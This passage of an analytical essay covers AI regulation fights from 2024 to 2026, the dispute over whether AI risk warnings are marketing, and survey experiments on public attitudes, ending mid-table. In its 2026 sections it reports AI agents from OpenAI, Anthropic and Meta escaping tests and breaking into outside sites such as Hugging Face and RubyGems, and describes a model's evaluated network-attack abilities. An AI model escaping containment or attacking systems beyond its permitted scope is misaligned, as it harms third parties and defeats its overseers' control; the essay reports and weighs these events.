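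The dilemma is worst for rare disasters. If AI models had a 5% chance each year of helping someone cause a mass-casualty attack, which would be an alarming risk, two years would still pass without an attack about 90% of the time (0.95² ≈ 0.90). The clean record that NetChoice pointed to in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, was therefore weak evidence about whether the risk was 5% or zero. A legislature needs other evidence to judge the risk, such as tests of how much a model helps a novice with the steps of making a weapon.

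In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is essential, but argue that governments that demand too much of it before acting will systematically neglect some dangers. They add that industries have used the same demand to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and oil companies did in the 1980s. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules, including better documentation and outside scrutiny of AI systems. Companies hold most of the relevant information, so governments that don't require disclosure may wait a long time for evidence.

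*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li, Arvind Narayanan and other academics, is the best-known statement of the other side. They argue that rules written without a good understanding of the risks may fail to reduce them and may do harm. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine or a textbook. They also want companies to be more transparent and governments to plan in advance how they will respond if certain AI abilities or harms appear.

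Both sides would have governments require more disclosure now, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime about dangers that nobody can yet measure. Casper and his co-authors think evidence is lacking partly because of who controls it, while Bommasani and his co-authors are more worried about bad rules that governments then find hard to repeal. That worry is a fair objection to licensing or shutdown rules, but a much weaker one to audits and incident reports, which are among the best ways to find out whether stricter rules are necessary.

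### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics co-led by Li to recommend a better approach. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), the group's report on AI guardrails was the first of its kind in the country. Wiener used it to write SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes a tumultuous year of negotiations between the veto and the signing.

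According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to disclose how they manage safety and to report critical safety incidents. It also bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers and sets civil penalties for violations. The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Government Technology notes that SB 53 also kept CalCompute from the earlier bill. It dropped that bill's shutdown requirement, yearly outside audit, ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and requirement that cloud companies check their customers.

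So SB 53 kept the provisions that produce information and lost most of those that could have stopped a company from doing something. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended. The law also kept whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the two provisions of SB 1047 that Lofgren had said she liked. It suited parts of the industry too. The Hill quotes Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, praising SB 53 for setting transparency requirements "without imposing prescriptive technical mandates".

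California later put back some of what it had removed when Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks. The bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, says in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the state had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so.

### The attempt to bar state laws

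While California was negotiating over SB 53, Congress considered pre-emption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's large budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a moratorium that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and automated decisions. General laws, such as those against fraud, would have stayed in force.

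Supporters mainly argued that companies could not cope with 50 different sets of rules and that a slower American industry would let China win. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, rewrote the measure so that states that regulated AI would lose access to some federal money for broadband. A compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years fell apart, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

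The senators who defeated the moratorium had different reasons, including states' rights, children's safety online and protection for musicians whose voices AI can copy. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that Congress should not block state protections before it had passed its own. In the House, the Georgia Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not known that the moratorium was in the bill she had voted for. She now opposed it, partly because nobody could tell what AI would be able to do in ten years. Greene saw this uncertainty as a reason to leave states free to act, whereas Lofgren's side in California had treated it as a reason to wait.

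OpenAI continued to argue against separate state rules. In a post about its 2025 letter to Newsom, it asked readers to imagine trying to win the Space Race if state-by-state regulations had tangled up California's aerospace and technology companies. It wanted states to treat companies that met federal and international safety guidelines as having done enough.

After Congress declined to bar state AI laws, Trump tried to block them by executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge the laws in court, and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, quotes the order's reasoning that AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" for the country to achieve global dominance.

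In January 2026 David Sacks defended the policy at the World Economic Forum in Davos. If the states had 1,200 different AI laws, he said, "I worry that we could lose the AI race." Legislators had introduced roughly that many bills but had enacted only a fraction of them. He also called gloom about AI a "self-inflicted injury". After GPT-5's launch, Sacks had written that predictions of AGI and mass job losses were overhyped. The two opinions are compatible, since a technology can be worth racing for even if it won't soon replace everyone, but they show how one person can use both a modest and a grand view of AI to argue against regulation.

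An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so it depends on the courts and on financial pressure, and it has not stopped states from passing AI laws. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes Trump as embracing some regulation by March 2026, as discontent with the technology industry grew before the midterm elections. Later that spring, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which borrows from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act and adds the outside audits that SB 53 had left out. thezvi's *AI #170* reports the bill's passage and also that Sacks and others persuaded the White House to drop a planned federal order on AI. By the autumn of 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules, so they remain in force unless a court blocks them.

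### Counting the reasons

The table sorts the reasons given in nine prominent statements from the two fights. "Too speculative" covers claims that AI is too weak, or its dangers too hypothetical, to need the rules in question. "Too valuable" covers claims that rules would hold back a technology that matters to the economy or to competition between countries.

| Statement | Target | Too speculative | Too valuable |
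|---|---|---|---|
| House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren's letter | SB 1047 | Yes | Yes |
| NetChoice and seven other groups | SB 1047 | Yes | Yes |
| California Chamber of Commerce and allies | SB 1047 | Yes | Yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2024 letter | SB 1047 | No | Yes |
| Newsom, veto message | SB 1047 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025 post | State AI laws | No | Yes |
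| Trump's order, quoted by Bove | State AI laws | No | Yes |
| Sacks at Davos, quoted by Bove | State AI laws | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **3 of 9** | **9 of 9** |

The classification involves some judgement. Newsom wanted better evidence, so a stricter reader might put him in both columns, which would make the count four out of nine. The statements also overlap, since Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, signed both coalition letters, and two of the nine statements are from OpenAI. This is a small sample of what opponents said, and a public letter may not give its sender's main reason. Even so, nobody in the table relied on the "too speculative" argument alone.

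Most of the statements also contained objections that fit neither column, about vague definitions, legal liability or the effect on open-source models. OpenAI's main objection in 2024 was that the federal government should write the rules, but the government had not written them two years later.

### The reverse argument

If the main argument against AI laws is that AI is too valuable to slow down, inflated claims about AI might hinder regulation more than dismissive ones do. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and so helps advertise them. Some critics of the industry think warnings about superintelligence are an example.

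The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the industry's power, makes the fullest case in a chapter on the mythology of AGI in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. It argues that when companies keep saying AGI is close, they attract investment and make AGI seem inevitable, since if one company doesn't build it, another will. Governments then have "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives, and they help their own country's companies get ahead. The institute says people who warn of extinction make matters worse by describing the same all-powerful technology, which encourages an arms race with China. Officials also start to treat engineers as experts on medicine and education, and pay less attention to the nurses who have to use the systems or to parents who object to facial recognition in schools.

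Other academics have extended the argument. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that promises about a distant future can keep investors and officials interested for much longer than ordinary hype because they are almost impossible to check now, and that the ideology behind them makes regulation look obsolete. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) claims that technology companies benefit from public fear because it diverts attention from real harms and strengthens the companies' authority over regulation.

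In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green, Shreya Chowdhary and Justine Zhang (2026) drop the question of accuracy altogether. They argue that hype is a problem because it helps the industry gain power and resources, spreads AI through society quickly, and leaves the public with little say over where AI is going. They therefore doubt that teaching people how AI works is the right response, and recommend organised opposition that undermines the promoters' legitimacy and builds support for other plans.

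The federal fight supports part of this. Cruz, Sacks, OpenAI and the White House all used the importance of AI, and the race with China in particular, as a reason for fewer state rules, but none of them needed to invoke AGI to do so. In its 2024 letter, OpenAI compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which is close to how Narayanan and Kapoor describe it. People can make the same argument about any technology that officials consider strategically important. AI Now's own example is from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on computing research, partly out of fear of Japan, before anyone had coined the term "AGI".

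The California fight is harder to reconcile with the claim that warnings about catastrophe help the industry. People who feared catastrophe wrote and backed SB 1047, and OpenAI, Meta and the industry's best-known investors opposed it. If the companies had spread fear to get the rules they wanted, it would be strange for them to oppose a bill that acted on that fear. Anthropic's support for the lighter SB 53 fits the claim better, though Anthropic may have supported the bill's transparency requirements because it thought they were useful.

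The warnings did not displace work on present harms either. In the month before the veto, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks. He had praised the legislature's bills on deepfakes, privacy and disruption to jobs, but he vetoed the bill about catastrophe. Legislators can also use the complaint about distraction against regulation, as Lofgren did in her letter. She cited the neglect of discrimination and deepfakes as a reason to set aside a bill that did not stop anybody from legislating on them.

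Green's version holds up better against these objections than AI Now's because it does not depend on AI being weak. The AI Now chapter repeats the claim that models can only "reflect, compress, even remix" what people have already made, which the mathematical proofs of 2026 make hard to defend. It also cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, but a government may need rules for systems well short of AGI. Green's version has the drawback of setting accuracy aside, when a legislature still has to decide what to regulate. An agency deciding whether to test models for their ability to help with bioweapons needs to know what the models can do, and a theory of the industry's power does not provide that information.

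### What dismissal did accomplish

The two fights support the inaction argument less than Kagan-Kans's essay suggests. The California legislature passed SB 1047 after opponents argued that the dangers it addressed were hypothetical, and Governor Newsom, who vetoed it, rejected that claim in writing. Some people who doubt AI's abilities supported the bill, including Marcus, who urged Newsom to sign it. In Washington, almost nobody who wanted to block state laws said that AI was weak.

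Doubt about the dangers helped opponents ask for delay. A legislator who wants to support innovation without seeming careless about safety can ask for more study, as Lofgren did, and the claim that the evidence is thin makes this request sound responsible. Newsom's veto message uses some of the same reasoning. He might well have vetoed the bill anyway, given the pressure from members of Congress and the industry's importance to his state, so the sceptical claims probably did more to help him justify the veto than to cause it.

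The delay did modest harm. Most of SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025, a year before SB 53 did. During 2025, the longest time horizon METR measured rose nearly sixfold, and California law did not require any developer to report a safety incident to the state. The loss of SB 1047's yearly audits may matter more. They would have begun in 2026, the year in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test.

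## Warnings of danger called a hoax: the disputes of 2026

In the fights over state laws, opponents of regulation mostly praised AI. In 2026 some of them also attacked the people who warned about it. Executives, investors, left-wing writers and eventually the president called the warnings advertising, a grift or a hoax. These versions of the marketing claim led to two large disputes that year. One, in April, was about a single model's skill at hacking, which outside testers could check within weeks, and the other, in September, was about human extinction, which nobody can test in the same way.

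### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), this was because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automatic tests had run five million times without detecting it.

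Anthropic gave the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It published details of some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others it published only a hash, a short code calculated from a document. Once the flaws are fixed and Anthropic releases the documents, anyone can use the hashes to confirm that it has not rewritten them since publishing the hashes.

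Many people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, called the affair "BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX's *Mythos Drama*. The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed, saying in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* that many smaller models were just as capable. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, accused the company of "fear-based marketing" and compared it to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell people a bomb shelter for $100 million, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. His comparison is about Anthropic's motives and doesn't deny the danger, since the person selling shelters really does have a bomb. Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million of free use, though it planned to charge them later.

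David Sacks had made a similar accusation before Mythos existed. In October 2025, while still the White House's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of hiding a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Regulatory capture means an industry gets the government to regulate it in ways that suit the industry.

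The technical objections were more useful. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport argued that a rise of 16 percentage points on one test was solid progress but no "nightmarish leap". He also passed on criticisms that Marcus had collected. Philo Groves noted that the model's attack on the Firefox browser worked only with some common security features switched off, and that it built on findings from an earlier Anthropic model. The head of Hugging Face said his staff had run the flaws that Anthropic highlighted through small, cheap models that anyone can download, and had got similar findings. That test was easier than the one Mythos faced, because recognising a flaw that someone has already located is much simpler than finding it among millions of lines of code.

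### What the British government's testers found

The AI Security Institute, a British government agency, tested Mythos that month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

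The harder test was a simulated attack on a company's network. It had 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost at most $12,500 at the prices Anthropic set for its partners. A criminal gang with access to such a model could therefore afford many attempts.

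The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly protected networks once given access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and this seemed to support the critics. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the network attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten, which no model had done before, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts, the improvement from three to six on the network attack could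 be partly luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for success on a previously unsolved attack.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains much of the confusion. People who thought Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 were often right about an early version, but Anthropic had given its partners a much stronger one. And if two companies could build models this good at hacking within weeks of each other, the public had more reason to worry, even though Anthropic's achievement was less unusual.

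The warning about hacking was largely accurate. But the critics were right that some of Anthropic's examples depended on favourable conditions, and that the company gained a lot of attention by announcing a product it would not sell to most people.

The White House took the warning seriously for a few weeks. According to Basu's *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026), Mythos worried officials enough in May that they considered having the government review the most capable models for up to 90 days before release. Sacks, who had left his White House job in March but still advised the president, argued along with industry leaders that three months was a very long time in AI and that the delay could let China catch up. Trump weakened the plan. Their argument depends on AI improving very fast, which contradicts the claim that it is all hype.

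### September 2026

In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta then admitted to similar incidents. In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for about four months and at OpenAI before that, publicly resigned. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on training models to have the right aims, said he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years was above 10%. Two more researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, left to join METR.

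On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer that "we need to slow down" and that the industry had lied about the risks for too long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Trump responded the next day by calling the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and saying that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He listed the fear of AI alongside climate change and the investigation into Russian election interference as "hoaxes", then telephoned a technology conference and promised the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, writes that Trump treated the warnings as a personal attack and a plot to deny him credit for the AI boom.

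Sacks had been saying much the same in calmer language. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a "psyop", a campaign of psychological manipulation, connected with the coming elections and competition from open models. He told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

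Sacks did, however, want AI companies to face product liability, the body of law that makes a manufacturer pay when a faulty product hurts someone. Amodei and Altman wanted the industry to slow down together, with a government process for approving models and a waiver from antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. Sacks replied that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it", and told them to stop pretending that they needed a waiver "so you can form a cartel". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that the European Union had chosen a course similar to his, and that from 9 December its strict liability rules would cover software sold on its own. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

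Companies know more than regulators about their own products, and liability for damage gives them a reason to use that knowledge. But a court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and a company cannot pay more than it has. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage and the company responsible was worth $1 trillion, the other $4 trillion would fall on everyone else, and the company would have had too little reason to prevent it. Liability therefore works much better for a chatbot's bad advice than for the disasters that Coxon described.

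### Powerful but harmless

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University who directs its robotics centre, also attacked the companies that week, but for a different reason. She said that their technology does not do what they claim and that they want a government handout, and she called their talk of slowing down "the biggest grift" she had ever seen, according to *AI Safety Debate Intensifies* (Chicago's Morning Answer, 2026).

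Trump and Sacks accepted that AI is powerful but denied that it is dangerous, or at least dangerous enough to need new rules. Their policy assumes that AI could decide a contest with China, and Trump boasts of the data centres and power plants that companies are building for it. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found the same combination among Republicans in Congress, who seemed to trust the technology and distrust the companies warning about it. The White House is therefore a poor example of the argument that dismissing AI as hype discourages regulation, because it resisted rules while insisting that AI was real and that America must have it first.

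A person can consistently believe that AI is powerful and that it will never turn on people, just as a jet engine is powerful but has no goals. It is harder to believe that AI is powerful and that its misuse isn't dangerous, because a model that can find flaws in every major operating system can find them for a criminal as well as for Microsoft. The administration had recognized this danger in May, when Mythos led it to consider reviewing models before release.

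The investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, argued that AI companies were spreading panic to hide slowing growth, according to Griffing (2026), in *‘Big Short’ Maven Michael Burry Argues AI Companies Are Hyping Panic*. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were also using fear to create excitement before possible public share offerings. IBTimes UK's *'Most Published Science Is Fake,' Says Michael Burry* (2026) reports that he supported his argument by citing a well-known essay by the medical researcher John Ioannidis on why many published findings are false. But that essay is as much a reason to doubt reassuring studies of AI as alarming ones.

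### Criti-hype

Sceptics on the left already had Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for warnings that make the thing they warn about sound impressive. Vinsel introduced the word in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, which Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* discusses. He was mainly criticising critics who repeat a company's boasts as warnings, so that "our product can read your mind" becomes "their product can read your mind, and that is terrifying".

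*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its sellers claim, shows how believing those claims can damage a law. Senator Jeff Merkley had worried that a government could use software sold as able to detect emotions from people's faces to pick out dissidents at a protest with great accuracy. The paper objects that this worry assumes the software works. A rule based on it would protect protesters but not job applicants, and might encourage employers to buy the software.

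This argument is strong when a product doesn't work, because then only the fear makes it look good, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a product that works. Warning that Mythos could break into networks would have been criti-hype if it couldn't, but the British testers found that it could.

Ioan Marc Jones applied the word to Coxon and Hubinger in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug. He defines it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of technology, so he is describing promotion by the industry's own staff, whereas Vinsel was mostly describing outsiders who fall for it. Jones complains that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would wipe out humanity and that journalists repeated round numbers like 10% without asking where they came from. The complaint about numbers is fair, because Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement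 and there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate it.

Jones also wrote that there was no evidence of AI improving itself. That was too strong, as METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic showed a few weeks later. But he says that the risk of AI helping to build bioweapons or attack vital infrastructure is real, and that exaggeration makes it harder for the public to see that risk. He wants rules based on information that people can verify, and he accuses the companies of keeping that information secret.

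Karl Bode, a journalist who covers technology and telecoms, describes the researchers in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) as "overpaid young gentlemen from IT" who "got spooked by their own card tricks". He argues that the American agencies meant to protect the public no longer function, and that coverage of doomsday hid this worse problem. He is right that it gets less attention, and a law about superintelligence would achieve little if nobody enforced it.

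Bode's argument against the warnings is weaker. He treats them as a claim that software is about to gain human-level awareness, and points out that there is no evidence for it. But Coxon warned about self-improving systems that people cannot control, and a system can be out of control without being aware of anything. Bode himself grants that criminals could use AI to make bioweapons or attack an energy grid, and that people have good reason to fear the new speed and scale of automated hacking.

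Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender made a better argument, about responsibility, in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition. In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026), whose title warns readers not to fall for the companies' exaggeration, they argue that the summer's break-ins came from poor security at the companies. They say that calling a model "rogue" shifts the blame from its maker to the product. People who take the warnings seriously can accept most of this. If a company cannot keep its agents inside a test, that is a reason both to hold it responsible and to worry about what more capable agents would do there.

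### Wolves and cockroaches

Two essays in left-wing magazines answered the sceptics that month. In one, Phillips quotes the socialist author Richard Seymour, who called the risk "100 percent bullshit", and the Current Affairs editor Nathan Robinson, who asked how AI could kill everybody. Phillips finds their suspicion understandable after the failed predictions of doom from overpopulation, tiny self-copying robots and the Large Hadron Collider.

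Phillips thinks sceptics have misread the story of the boy who cried wolf. A wolf does come in the story, and the false alarms matter because they stop people from responding to it. Jones uses the same story against the companies, but the two writers disagree less than their headlines suggest. Jones blames the people who raise false alarms, while Phillips urges everyone else to check for danger anyway.

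Phillips also lists the millennium bug among the failed predictions, but little went wrong in 2000 partly because the warnings led programmers to spend years correcting dates in old software. A past warning was false only if the harm would not have happened even without the precautions.

In The Nation, David Futrelle compares AI incidents to cockroaches, since someone who sees one in a flat can assume there are more. He lists the disclosures that followed OpenAI's, including four break-ins by Anthropic's agents, one by Meta's, and attacks by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki and on RubyGems, a code repository that much of the software industry uses. Security researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had attacked more than two dozen sites in all.

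The cockroach comparison is a good argument that the known incidents are a minimum, because researchers and reporters uncovered several before the company confirmed them. It is less useful for judging how bad the next one will be. Futrelle relies on Ajeya Cotra for that. She was one of the outside researchers who investigated the first break-in for OpenAI, and she felt that the break-in was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her estimate, like Hubinger's 10%, is an expert's impression, not a measurement.

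### Testing the marketing explanation

People who call the warnings marketing rarely say what evidence would change their minds. The table lists what we would expect to see if the warnings were mainly meant to sell AI.

| If the warnings were mainly marketing, one would expect | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside testers find much less than the company described | The AI Security Institute found that Mythos was a clear advance at hacking, though only against undefended networks |
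| Only people who stand to gain give warnings | Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned of risks to banks, and researchers gave up jobs at AI companies |
| Companies publicise their own alarming incidents | OpenAI disclosed the first break-in, but outsiders uncovered others, and it called the attack on RubyGems "benign" |
| Warnings come shortly before companies sell shares | Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all spoke out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares |
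| Companies ask for rules that help them | They asked for an antitrust waiver and an approval process |

The first three expectations mostly failed. The behaviour over RubyGems is particularly hard to explain, since a company that wanted people to think its agents were frighteningly powerful would have no reason to play down an attack. Coxon's resignation is also a strange way to promote a company. Sacks's suspicion that somebody orchestrated it is not evidence, and if he is right, there should be messages or payments that prove it.

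The timing of the warnings is only weak evidence that they were marketing. Sacks was already complaining about Anthropic's warnings in October 2025, and a company that warns people all the time will also do so shortly before it sells shares, whether or not it is sincere. It would be much better evidence of marketing if the warnings stopped after the sale, and strong evidence against it if they continued even when they lowered the share price.

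The companies' requests are the best evidence of self-interest. An approval process that replaced product liability would protect a company from lawsuits, and Sacks was right to object to that. Trump raised a good objection to his own side's view when he asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. They may want the rules because smaller competitors would be hurt more, or because they believe their own warnings. Both may be true, since a person who fears a technology may still prefer rules that suit their employer.

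Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is similarly ambiguous. Robert Wiblin argued that it cost the company a fortune, since the model could have pushed revenue towards hundreds of billions of dollars a year. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that he gave no source for that figure and that Anthropic may simply have been advertising an unready model ahead of a share sale. The suggestion that it was unready does not fit well with the British tests, or with partners having used the model for weeks. By October Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted security professionals. That is consistent both with carefully selling a dangerous product and with having used the danger as advertising.

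Marketing probably affects how companies phrase and time their warnings, but it does not explain why the warnings exist. The warning about hacking is believable because independent tests support it. There is much less reason to believe the warning about extinction, because Coxon and Hubinger seem sincere but could still be wrong.

### What governments did next

The most ambitious response came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. In early September they announced a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI, pause advanced research until the country had strict new safety rules, and tell the government to seek international treaties. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine's main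 objection, as its headline indicates, is that the ban would cover AI that already exists. Any ban on superintelligence has to define in advance which abilities count, and a cautious list may include some that existing models already have.

Sanders and Trump both believe AI is extremely powerful, but they reach opposite conclusions about what the government should do. By early December the bill had not become law. Casar said in November that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress, and Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

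The White House did not return to the 90-day review it had considered in May. In September Trump announced a new post of AI "czar", and the people mentioned for it included Chamath Palihapitiya, who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks. Sacks backed a campaign operation worth more than $100 million to help candidates who support Trump's AI policy and punish those who want tougher rules. According to Basu, people inside the AI companies worried that warnings about disaster would come to sound like opposition to Trump, and that safety would become another partisan issue.

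Some on the left also didn't want Democrats to take up the warnings. After voters rejected many pro-AI candidates in November, Bender and Hanna complained on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, that leading Democrats were responding by moving closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" grifters. The episode, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), shows that calling the warnings marketing can also make people suspicious of safety rules they might otherwise support.

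Trump was more open to limits when he dealt with China. In September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, though two months earlier he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president. Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that neither government put this in a written statement.

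## Does believing that AI is powerful make people want rules? Surveys and experiments

The inaction argument assumes that believing AI is powerful makes people want rules. Trump and Sanders agreed that AI is powerful and wanted opposite policies, but two politicians are too few to show whether the assumption generally holds. Researchers have tested it, mostly on voters, by changing what people read about AI or giving them AI to use, then asking what the government should do.

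The survey and experimental results count against the simple argument that believing AI is powerful makes people want rules. People who think AI is dangerous tend to want rules, but learning that AI is capable does not reliably make people want more of them. No one has yet run an experiment on how dismissive writing about AI affects lawmakers.

### A date for losing your job

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a survey experiment on 2,440 American adults, which they later published in The Journal of Politics. They randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from legal clerks to nurses. One of these groups read that this AI would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI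 would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecast groups, they found more worry about unemployment caused by technology than among people who had read no forecast, but no more support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Earlier dates did not generally cause more worry than later ones, and only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) that people may have found the 2060 forecast more believable than a forecast of imminent disruption.

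The inaction argument predicts that people who hear that powerful AI is coming soon will want the government to act. People who heard this worried a little more but wanted the same policies as before, which counts against the argument. Menon and Zhang point out that studies of other risks have often found the same thing.

The evidence is weak, though. The policies mostly concerned jobs, and someone alarmed by the forecast might want safety tests for AI models without wanting a basic income. The subjects were also ordinary adults, and legislators, who hear from lobbyists, party leaders and their own staff, may react differently.

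The treatment was one short text, and it barely changed people's forecasts of when automation would arrive. An experiment can't reveal much about the effects of a belief if few people adopt it. If the text convinced one reader in ten, and each convinced reader became 20 percentage points more likely to support a policy, support in the whole group would rise by only two points. With about 600 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, even after pooling the three forecasts. The results therefore make a large effect unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

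### Cheerful and gloomy politicians

A larger experiment did find an effect on what people wanted from government. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before collecting the data, so they could not quietly choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

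Some survey participants read a statement about automation and AI by a fictional politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to keep the country at the forefront of technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two, and a control group read nothing. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI.

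In the control group, 64% said yes. Everyone in the survey was also asked whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements.

| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention | Change in share willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
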